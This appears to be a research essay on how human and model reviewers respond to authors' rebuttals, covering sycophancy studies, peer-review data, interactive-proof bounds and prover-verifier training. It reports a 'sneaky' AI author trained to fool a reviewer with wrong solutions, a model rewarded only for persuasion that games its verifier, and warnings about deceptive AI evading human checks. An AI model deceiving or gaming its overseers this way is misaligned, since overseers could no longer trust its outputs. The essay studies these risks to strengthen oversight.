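Telling models not to be sycophantic did little to help in *TRUTH DECAY*. An instruction to be sceptical of information from the user made little consistent difference. An instruction not to agree with a statement merely because the user had made it lowered Llama's accuracy after seven challenges in all four types of conversation.

There is better evidence for presenting the reply as a third party's text. Kim and Khashabi recommend giving the model the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. This format had the largest gap between valid and invalid changes. Applying the averages for the full rebuttal and the side-by-side comparison to the earlier example of a reviewer who flags 15 of 20 wrong outputs and 16 of 80 right ones gives a rough idea of the benefit.

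| Treatment of the author's replies | Real errors still flagged | False alarms left | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replies | 15 | 16 | 0.59 |
| Replies as rebuttals in conversation | 8.2 | 5.4 | 0.49 |
| Objections and replies side by side | 10.3 | 7.1 | 0.55 |

The side-by-side version keeps about two more real errors, but also nearly two more false alarms. At these rates, replies lower F1 however the reviewer receives them. A reviewer that can look up the code should do better than a model choosing between two arguments, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

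For a bare answer, removing only the speaker's personal tone protected right answers but also cut corrections of wrong ones from 93% to 32%. It would therefore suit only a reviewer whose objections are usually right.

Another approach is to require evidence from the work under review. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), a system for finding weaknesses in scientific papers, a model playing the author answers each criticism separately. It rates how valid the criticism is and how strongly the paper supports that rating. The exchange lasts at most three rounds, and the system drops criticisms that score too low on validity and evidence. A rebuttal without evidence should have little effect if the ratings are sound. But the model playing the author supplies those ratings, and a real author would have a stake in the outcome that the model lacks.

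To reduce distraction, a summary may work better than the whole conversation. Huang and colleagues replaced each of a model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, and across four models, including GPT-5.2, later replies were often as good as or better than those written with the full history. This lends some support to Song's untested idea of giving second reviewers a summary, which might limit Review Target Drift, but Huang and colleagues studied everyday conversations, not reviews.

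To counter stubbornness, Tsui added the word "Wait" after a model's error, which reduced the blind spot by 89%. However, every reply in that test contained an error, so a prompt that made models doubt everything they had written would have scored just as well. Such doubt can do harm, since models abandoned 42.5% of their right answers when Kim and Khashabi asked them "Are you sure?"

Recording a verdict before reading the reply does not by itself stop a model from giving way. Kim and Khashabi's models had all answered and explained their reasoning before they saw the rebuttal, and many still gave way. The *SycEval* comparison suggests that an earlier answer offers only a little protection. The record may be more useful to others than to the reviewer. When a reviewer withdraws an objection, a fresh session could compare the objection with the reply without knowing who had changed their mind,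 and a person could check any cases where the two verdicts differ.

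## How do human reviewers respond to an author's explanations?

A reviewer may stick to a mistaken objection after the author has refuted it, or may drop a correct objection and adopt the author's account.

| | Reviewer keeps the objection | Reviewer drops the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Objection was right | Correct | Adopts the author's mistaken account |
| Objection was wrong | Sticks to a mistaken first review | Correct |

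Reviewers who learn to stand firm will give up fewer of their correct objections but keep more of their mistakes, and learning to be open-minded has the opposite effect. Hardly any experiments measure both errors in the same people, so the evidence on each comes mostly from different studies.

### Do reviewers stick to their first scores?

Researchers often complain that reviewers ignore their rebuttals. One possible reason is that reviewers anchor on their own first scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) examined this in a randomised trial, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. They asked 108 computer scientists, nearly all of them PhD students, to review the same short, fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites.

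The paper under review presented its main result in an animated figure. For half of the reviewers, the animation worked and showed a rating rising from 2.21 to 2.63. For the other half, it was stuck on the first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23. After these reviewers had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and let them revise their scores. If they weren't anchored, their revised scores should match those of the reviewers who had seen the working figure from the start. Because the experimenter blamed a technical fault, reviewers had no reason to mark the paper down for its authors' carelessness.

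| Average score | Frozen figure | Same reviewers after the correction | Working figure from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The frozen figure affected how well the evidence supported the conclusions, which the evaluation score covers. After the correction, reviewers closed the whole gap on that score and about three quarters of the gap on the overall score. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring on either score (p = 0.61 for both).

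However, the trial was too small to rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues measured the effect as the probability that a random reviewer from the working-figure group gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the corrected group, counting ties as half. With no anchoring, this would be 50%. They estimated 50% for the overall score (95% confidence interval 40% to 61%) and 49% for the evaluation score (38% to 59%). Before the correction, the figures were 59% and 64%. The overall scores are therefore compatible with the correction having had no effect. The evaluation scores rule that out, but nearly two thirds of the original difference could have remained.

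Liu and colleagues had planned to detect a difference of a quarter of a point, but the scores varied more than they expected. From the variances they report, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points in the overall score. The frozen figure had initially lowered that score by only 0.5 points.

Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction changed their overall score, and 22 changed their evaluation score. Yet as a group, their scores ended up close to those of reviewers who had seen the working figure from the start. So an unchanged score is weak evidence of stubbornness, as many reviewers may have thought that the better result didn't deserve a higher score.

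Reviewers with little confidence in their judgment finished half a point below their counterparts. This could be a sign of anchoring among unsure reviewers, but each group had only 13 of them.

The correction in this trial was true and obvious, and no author argued for it. The trial could detect reviewers who stuck to a mistaken score, but not reviewers who would have accepted a false explanation. It also left out the social pressure of a real conference, where a reviewer may defend a position to save face in front of colleagues.

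### Score changes after rebuttals

Real conferences have far more data. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares archived scores with final ones for more than 70,000 reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025. The score changes given earlier come from this comparison.

In 2025, 75% of scores stayed the same, but this overstates how reluctant reviewers were to change their scores, because it includes reviews that authors didn't answer. Counts from Kargaran and colleagues imply that 30% of scores rose when the author replied and 4% when the author didn't. Some of that difference probably arose because authors didn't answer reviews they considered hopeless.

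In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied ACL 2018, a conference on language processing, and found that 245 scores rose after authors replied to reviews, 248 fell and 3,377 stayed the same. At ICLR in 2025, increases outnumbered decreases by about 17 to 1. Reviewers may be more accommodating at ICLR because it publishes their reviews and discussions. Authors there can also revise their papers, so a higher score may reflect a better paper.

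Reviewers also react to each other. At both conferences, a reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores predicted score changes better than anything in the author's reply. Kargaran and colleagues found that many ICLR scores changed within an hour of the reviews' release, mostly upwards, which was too soon for most authors to have written a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. However, in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that the first argument in a discussion between reviewers sways the outcome.

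Authors may be able to use reviewers' wish to agree with each other. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that, in data from ICLR 2022, replies that mentioned another reviewer succeeded 28.9% of the time, compared with 21.0% for other replies. The difference could instead be because authors who could cite a favourable reviewer were already in a stronger position.

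The content of a reply seems to matter somewhat. Gao and colleagues rated replies to about 300 criticisms. Strong replies gave line numbers and figures and often disagreed with the reviewer, while weak ones tended to be polite, admit the fault and promise vaguely to fix it. Replies that came before a rise in score were more likely to point to specific lines and tables. Kargaran and colleagues likewise found that clarifications backed by evidence were more likely to precede a rise than generic defences. Reviewers' response to specifics is encouraging, but a specific reply can still be wrong.

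These data can't show whether reviewers were right to change their scores, because nobody knows the correct scores. The conference's decisions don't settle this either, because they depended partly on the scores. In 2025, ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average score had risen and 8% of those whose score hadn't changed.

A conference could test how replies affect human reviewers by planting known errors in a few papers, as Song did with artifacts for model reviewers, and having their authors send true replies to some reviewers and false replies to others. Nobody appears to have done this with human reviewers.

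### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Experiments with AI systems provide more direct evidence, because the experimenters know the right answers. In each of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, the AI answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine, and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own best guess, then questioned an AI (OpenAI's GPT-3.5) as much as they liked and answered again. For each participant, the AI had the right answer to three of the questions and the wrong answer to one. Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

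| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants' first guesses | 55% |
| After questioning the AI | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the AI | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

Participants did much better with the AI than without it, but their overall accuracy with it was 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have reached by copying its answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy.

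The overall figures don't show that participants were much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Each of the 192 participants saw one such case, and 72 of them (38%) still answered correctly. The other 62% sided with the AI. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that participants sided with the AI about 82% of the time when it was right.

Their confidence showed the same pattern. At the average rates of change that Recchia and colleagues report, someone who began undecided would have ended up giving the AI's answer an 82% chance of being correct when it was right and a 69% chance when it was wrong. The conversation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it made them more confident in both.

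Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which participants avoided the AI's mistake. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from the AI's replies, or both. In another 20, the AI argued for the right answer this time. The rest included slips, prior knowledge and conversations that yielded nothing useful. By this count, questioning helped people avoid a wrong answer in 40 of 192 cases, or about one in five. These successes also depended on the AI contradicting itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a more consistent or competently deceptive AI would be harder to catch.

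The arguments for both sides did help when the AI was wrong. Participants who had read them were then right more often than those who hadn't (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs replicating. Participants who had read both arguments also moved less towards the AI's answer in general. Because the AI was mostly right, this made their stated confidence less accurate than that of the other group, who mostly trusted it.

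### Checking an AI's argument online

Giving a reviewer seven minutes per question and no outside sources is a harsh test. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 well-paid freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final verdict. They couldn't question GPT-4, so the study tested explanations followed by independent checking.

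Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one task, participants chose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the top item on the list was to look up the exact meaning of the word *klaku*.

The lists didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% right and those without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the lists did significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, for which Recchia and colleagues had changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

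The lists appear to have made participants more sceptical of GPT-4's answers only when those answers were right. Participants with a list moved less towards the right answers than the others did, but just as far towards the wrong ones. The quality of the questions may explain this, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert to useful information. An author who suggests what to check can waste a reviewer's time without meaning to deceive.

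Participants also failed to correct GPT-4's mistakes after twenty minutes of research. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what we already believe. A participant might have found support for one true claim in the argument and taken it as support for the conclusion.

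This is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. GPT-4 may have been wrong on questions where online sources are misleading, in which case people who had never seen its answer would also have moved towards the wrong one. Ruling this out would require a large group of people who did the same research without GPT-4.

Recchia and colleagues had a small group of this kind, ten people who saw nothing from the AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored lower than almost all of them. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%, so the tight cluster of scores around 74% in the main study suggests that participants mostly deferred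 to it.

A reviewer who merely agrees with the author adds little, even if the verdict is usually right. If an unaided person is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on 61% of two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. Their mistakes are probably partly related, since both find hard questions hard, which would lower the 89%. The agreement is informative only if the person did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer.

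### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

People can also do worse with an explanation than with no help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons." Other people had written the claims to be misleading, using facts from Wikipedia. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help.

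Some participants saw only the claim. Some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. The verdict in the explanation was correct for 78% of the claims.

Passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, and explanations raised it to 74%. People took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But the two kinds of help had very different effects depending on whether ChatGPT was right. The table also includes the figures calculated above for people who questioned GPT-3.5.

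| Study | Help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | None | 61% | 49% |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Questioning GPT-3.5 | about 82% | 38% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they didn't notice the errors. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

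Whether explanations or passages are better depends on how often the AI is right. Accuracy was 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations lead to more correct verdicts only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right slightly more often than that, so the overall scores were nearly equal. Even with a more accurate AI, passages are better for a reviewer who cares most about catching errors, because they help more when the AI is wrong.

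Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One group read two ChatGPT arguments, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, and another group read both the explanation and the passages. Both made people less likely to believe wrong explanations, but neither gave better overall accuracy than the passages alone. Similarly, in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both sides helped when the AI was wrong but did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

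The participants who questioned GPT-3.5 had recorded a guess beforehand and those who read ChatGPT's explanations had not, but both groups followed the AI at similar rates when it was wrong (62% and 65%). The tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but the similar rates suggest that writing down an opinion first gives little protection if the opinion is only a guess. First guesses in the study by Recchia and colleagues were barely better than chance, so participants had little reason to defend them.

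### Discussing each point with the AI

A more structured conversation may do better. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 153 people predicted whether a university would admit each of four applicants. One group worked alone. The second made a prediction, then saw the AI's prediction and how much each part of the application had contributed to it. The third rated every part of the application, compared their ratings with the AI's, and discussed the disagreements with the AI.

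The AI's replies drew on the admissions data. If someone wrote that a grade average of 3.16 wasn't bad, the system could reply with where that average ranked among all applicants.

People who discussed the disagreements relied on the AI more appropriately than people who only saw its explanation. This is promising, though each person judged only four applicants and each group had about 50 people.

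Conversation may not be what made the difference, because the AI also gave ground. After each exchange, it moved its rating towards the person's using the formula

new rating = [(1 − *U*) × AI's rating + *S* × person's rating] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*),

where *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI thinks that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks they take away 5. If the AI is certain and the argument gets full marks, the new rating is the midpoint, +4. If the argument gets half marks, it is +7.

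People tend to trust an AI less when it visibly backs down than when it holds its position, so they may have been slower to follow its mistakes. A language model scored the arguments on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, so someone who argued well for a mistaken view could also have talked the AI out of a correct one. The AI conceded according to a formula, which few authors with a stake in the verdict would do. The discussion group also had to commit to a view on every part of the application, which may have helped them even without the conversation.

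### Forming a view before hearing from the author

Auditors routinely face this problem. When a figure in a company's accounts changes unexpectedly, they ask the managers to explain it. The managers know far more about the business than the auditors do, but they also have an interest in the answer. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, calls it a Type II error when an auditor accepts a client's explanation that nothing is wrong although something is. A reviewer who accepts an author's wrong account makes the same mistake.

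Some audit clients may try to divert their auditors' attention. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, describes "baiting tactics" that could keep auditors away from a deliberate misstatement, such as making diversionary statements or leaving other errors for them to find. A software author could similarly answer a question about one function with a long account of another.

In one experiment, senior auditors estimated what a company's figures should be and then investigated a discrepancy. Some saw the company's unaudited figures before estimating, and others saw them afterwards. Those who saw the figures first investigated less well and reached poorer judgments. The experiment varied when the auditors saw the company's figures, not when they heard its explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about replies. But it does show that the order in which professionals see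 information can affect their judgment in their normal work.

The auditors' estimate differs from the guesses in the AI studies because the auditors knew enough to make a good one. A code reviewer could do the same by writing down what a program should return for a few inputs before reading the code or the author's description. The reviewer could then check any later explanation against those expected results. Writing them down might make the reviewer a little more attached to a mistaken expectation, but a test the reviewer can run would settle most such disputes.

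Experience also seems to help. In another experiment, audit seniors judged how reliable a company's internal controls were. The less experienced ones gave more favourable assessments when management's own assessment was favourable, while the more experienced ones weren't swayed. The researchers attribute this to auditors learning over time to recognise attempts at persuasion.

According to the Journal of Accountancy, auditing standards and theory indicate that auditors should revise their plans to address a higher risk if nothing corroborates management's explanation for an unexpected change. A code reviewer who followed that rule would respond to the author's unsupported assurance by examining the code more closely instead of closing the comment.

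## When does a reply count as evidence?

Auditors who can't corroborate a manager's explanation are supposed to look harder at the accounts. Under the stricter rule of interactive proof theory, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, a reply counts as evidence only if the reviewer uses it in a check that has a known chance of catching a false claim, however the author answers.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a classic example. An author claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. If the networks are large, the reviewer may have no practical way to check this. But the reviewer can secretly pick one, shuffle its labels and ask the author which one it was. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful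 author can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the author can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one question half the time, and ten questions in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

The author's reply here is just "the first one", and how convincing it sounds makes no difference. By contrast, "4 lines above is the check" only tells the reviewer where to look, though it sounds informative. It becomes evidence when the reviewer looks at the code, and its strength depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice if the check lets negative values through.

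A review procedure is sound if it rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the author does. It is complete if it nearly always accepts a true claim that an author defends honestly. Neither property guarantees the other, since a procedure that accepts every claim is complete and one that rejects every claim is sound.

Neither property depends on how the author found the answer, so a model's account of its own reasoning doesn't have to be true if the reviewer checks the claim itself.

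### Allowing for mistakes on both sides

In the textbook version of the theory, the reviewer is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly. Human reviewers make mistakes in their checks, and even an honest author sometimes answers badly. Zhang and colleagues extended the theory in their September paper to cover both kinds of mistake.

In their model, the claim stays fixed throughout the review. In each round, the reviewer asks for a detail, the author supplies it, and the reviewer runs a check. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim after enough passes, and rejects it if the allotted rounds run out first. Three numbers describe each round:

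- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer carries it out correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest author defending a true claim gives an adequate answer, meaning one that is truthful and sufficient to pass a correct check.

A false claim fails a round if the reviewer carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the problem. This happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The calculation assumes the worst about the reviewer's mistakes, namely that a bungled check always passes. For a true claim, the worst case is that every inadequate answer or bungled check leads to rejection, so it passes with probability at least *ac*. Multiplying over *n* rounds gives two bounds:

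chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − *c*₁(1 − *q*₁)] × … × [1 − *c*ₙ(1 − *q*ₙ)]

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × … × *a*ₙ*c*ₙ

The author's reliability, *a*, appears only in the second bound, so the protection against false claims doesn't require an honest author. If the reviewer never slips and *q* is the same in every round, the first bound is *q*ⁿ, the idealised formula that Sedoc and colleagues gave in May.

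The rounds don't have to be independent, as long as *q* and *c* hold in each round regardless of what happened earlier. The bound therefore holds even if the author fits each answer to its previous ones and the reviewer can't reset the author's memory between questions.

### How many checks are enough?

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, *q* is 0.20 and an honest author always answers adequately (*a* = 1). The reviewer is careful but gets slightly worse each round, with *c* starting at 0.985 and falling by 0.001 each time. A false claim passes the first check with probability at most 1 − 0.985 × 0.8 = 0.212, and the second with probability at most 1 − 0.984 × 0.8 = 0.2128. Requiring two passes therefore lowers the probability of accepting a false claim to at most 0.212 × 0.2128, or about 4.5%. The table continues the calculation.

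| Passes required | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 11 | under 0.00001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | under 0.00001% | 22.0% |

Zhang and colleagues set limits of 10% for false acceptance and 20% for false rejection. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 would meet both limits.

Each extra check lets through only about a fifth of the remaining false claims, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The benefit shrinks quickly because few false claims remain, while the share of true claims rejected keeps rising by roughly two percentage points per round. If true and false claims are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, three checks give the lowest combined error bound. A reviewer looking for security holes would want more checks, and one who sees mostly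 sound work would want fewer.

When the reviewer's time is limited, a longer review also leaves less of it for each check. Zhang and colleagues modelled this by dividing a fixed amount of effort equally among the checks. The minimum was always two checks, but the maximum rose from four with the least effort available to ten with nine times as much. They chose the formula linking effort to accuracy for illustration, so the exact numbers mean little.

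### One conflict in a long schedule

To use these bounds, a reviewer needs a value for *q*. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, it comes from choosing checks at random. A model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before asking anything, the organiser lists every requirement for the schedule, including that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, that check fails whatever the model replies.

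Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. A random check misses the violation 19 times out of 20, so *q* is 0.95. Even if the organiser never makes a mistake, a bad schedule has a 5.1% chance of passing 58 checks, and getting that chance below 5% takes 59. Checking each requirement once would find the violation for certain in 20 checks. Random draws are wasteful partly because they repeat requirements, but even without repeats, the chance of having missed the violation is still 5% after 19 checks.

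Zhang and colleagues' schedule has ten sessions and 100 requirements, and their organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly. Reducing false acceptance to 5% then takes 332 consecutive passes, or 1,663 if the organiser picks a requirement at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up whatever looks suspicious. A sound schedule would almost never pass that many checks, because the organiser has only a 12% chance of getting even 20 in a row right. With a limit of 20 rounds, the organiser would have to reject every schedule, so the review would never accept a bad one but would be useless.

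This probably understates what a sensible organiser could do, because following up suspicious entries should find conflicts much faster than drawing at random. But the author's answers can influence what looks suspicious, and nobody knows in advance how often a hunch will expose a false claim, so the theory assumes no benefit from hunches. The organiser can still mix them with random draws under the theory, provided the chance of a random draw is fixed before each round and the author can't tell which kind of question it is answering.

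### Five small checks against one large one

Random checks do much better in Zhang and colleagues' other example. The author claims that multiplying two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, A and B, modulo 101 gives a third table, C. Multiplying A and B directly takes 15,600 additions and multiplications.

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test in 1977. The reviewer picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *t*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times *t*. If C is correct, the two always match.

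If C is wrong, the difference between the true product and C has at least one non-zero entry. Switching the corresponding digit of *t* from 0 to 1 changes the gap between two of the compared numbers by that entry, so the gap can't be zero for both values of the digit. A wrong C therefore fails at least half the time, and *q* is 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues compared five of these tests, which take 11,700 operations in total, with one full multiplication. The reviewer had the same total effort in both cases, and the target rates were 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection.

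| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 8.9% | Yes |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 6.2% | No |

A multiplication done perfectly would catch every error, so its *q* is 0. But Zhang and colleagues assume that a person has a 6.2% chance of getting it wrong, and nothing else in the review would catch that mistake. Doing it twice with the same reliability would cut false acceptance to 0.4% but raise false rejection to 12%, which misses the target for false rejection. Each small test may let through half of the wrong tables, but the reviewer carries it out correctly about 99% of the time, so each repetition adds little risk of a mistake.

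The advantage is narrow, though, because with four small tests a person accepts too many false claims, and with six, rejects too many true ones. It also depends on how much harder the full multiplication is for a person, which Zhang and colleagues assumed without measuring. When they halved the full multiplication's assumed mental load, it met both targets, with about 3.4% of each kind of error. Its false acceptance rate was then nearly the same as with the five small tests, and its false rejection rate was much lower.

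### What separates the two cases

A single wrong number in C shows up in at least half of the possible tests, however large the tables are. But a conflict in a schedule may affect only one requirement, so a random check is less likely to find it as the list of requirements grows.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) draws a similar distinction for tasks that depend on many small facts or human judgments. It calls a task robust if its conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Spot checks are enough for a robust task, because an author would have to falsify more than that fraction to change the conclusion, and a random check would then have a fair chance of finding a false answer. "No conflicts" isn't robust, since a single false answer can change the conclusion. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no procedure for questioning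 a single author can solve this problem for every task.

A weaker claim, that the schedule violates at most 10% of the requirements, would be much easier to check. If it were false, more than one random check in ten would fail on average. With a reviewer who makes no mistakes, requiring 29 passes in a row would bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, whether the list had 100 requirements or 10,000. But the weaker claim wouldn't be enough for an organiser who needs every speaker to be in the right room.

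Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This seems less helpful for their own example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If three people judged each passage, two wrong answers about one passage, a tiny fraction of all the answers, would be enough to approve a bad contract. Chen and colleagues also show that a single look-up can be enough if the source of facts has a suitable algebraic structure, though this protects only against authors with limited computing power.

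Software contains both kinds of error. A wrong tax formula shows up on almost any invoice, while thousands of random tests might miss a bug that appears only when one field is negative. For the second kind, a reviewer would do better to examine every branch of the code or ask for a formal proof that a program can check.

### What the bounds leave out

Most questions reviewers ask have no known *q*. Zhang and colleagues require *q* to hold against every possible author, so an average from past reviews isn't enough. A model reviewer's overall impression isn't enough either, as the group's simulations showed when Haiku failed on the harder questions.

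The reviewer's reliability, *c*, is just as hard to establish. It has to hold even when a dishonest author gives accurate information in a form that makes the check difficult. Even small steps can be hard for people to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

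Clarifying questions produce no evidence, though they use up rounds. By this standard, a developer's explanation of why a piece of code exists never counts towards accepting the code. The explanation may still help the reviewer decide where to look next, and that may be most of its value in ordinary code review.

The false-acceptance limit also applies to only one review of one claim. If an author submits ten different false versions and each independently has a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 40%.

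Finally, the theory doesn't show that a conversation is better than a static list of the same checks. Freivalds' test needs no conversation, because the reviewer can run it on the submitted tables. In the schedule example, the author only points to records that the organiser already has. The exchange is essential in the example of the two networks, where the reviewer can't answer the question alone and the author mustn't know in advance which network the reviewer will pick, but few questions in ordinary review meet those conditions.

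### Training authors to give checkable answers

Training can make an author's answers easier or harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only to answer school mathematics problems correctly. The model became very accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people struggled to judge them in the 45 seconds allowed.

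They then trained an author against a much smaller model acting as the reviewer. In each round, the reviewer learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones on problems with known answers. The author then earned rewards for convincing the reviewer, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The next reviewer learned from examples of both. They aimed for approximate completeness and soundness, meaning that the reviewer accepts the helpful author's correct solutions and similar authors can't easily fool it.

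Over the rounds, the sneaky author needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the reviewer. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful author's solutions, although the training had used a small model's judgments instead of theirs. In a pilot study with design flaws, however, people became worse at judging the sneaky author's solutions, in which the mistakes grew subtler.

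The method worked only when the reviewer was neither too weak nor too similar to the author. The process became unstable when the reviewer's original training had taken a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the author's, and a reviewer as large as the author didn't become harder to fool.

Another experiment by Kirchner and colleagues bears on Roger's proposal to let an AI choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible. They rewarded an author only for convincing the reviewer, not for being right. The author eventually learned to produce wrong answers that the reviewer rated highly, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the reviewer on such answers generally delayed this drop in accuracy, and some of the larger reviewers eventually prevented it throughout training. That is mildly encouraging for Roger's proposal, but the retraining required known answers, which are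 usually missing where people most need oversight. A pilot study, also with design flaws, found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that making solutions checkable also reduced accuracy, to about 60% compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee tried this by training a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of problems right, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for ordinary prover-verifier training.

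The comparison may overstate the translator's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary method may have done badly partly because their version of it didn't let the author reason before writing its solution. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A faithful translator also has to argue for the solver's wrong answers, so the reviewer still has to catch those.

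This kind of training doesn't provide a known *q*, because it tests the reviewer only against attacks researchers have tried. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative from Amit and colleagues (2025), who train an author to satisfy a fixed checking procedure written by people. The procedure limits how often false claims get through, and training affects only how often the author proves true ones.

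Even strong models often fail to prove true claims to a fixed checker. Shu and colleagues gave models 40 tasks in which they had to defend a true claim over several rounds. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21 of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in about 9. In the run analysed in detail, Sol had found the right method in 8 of its 16 failures but still didn't complete the proof. The success rates are a poor guide to everyday review, because Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed. But a reviewer who uses a demanding procedure should expect to reject some true claims because the author can't defend them in the required form.

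## Can the questions stop an author from fitting one answer to another?

A developer tells a reviewer that a function is safe because "the input is validated". The reviewer asks whether the function rejects negative numbers, and the developer says the calling code does that. Twenty questions later, the reviewer asks whether the calling code rejects them, and the developer says the function does. Each reply sounds fine on its own, and the reviewer may never notice that they conflict.

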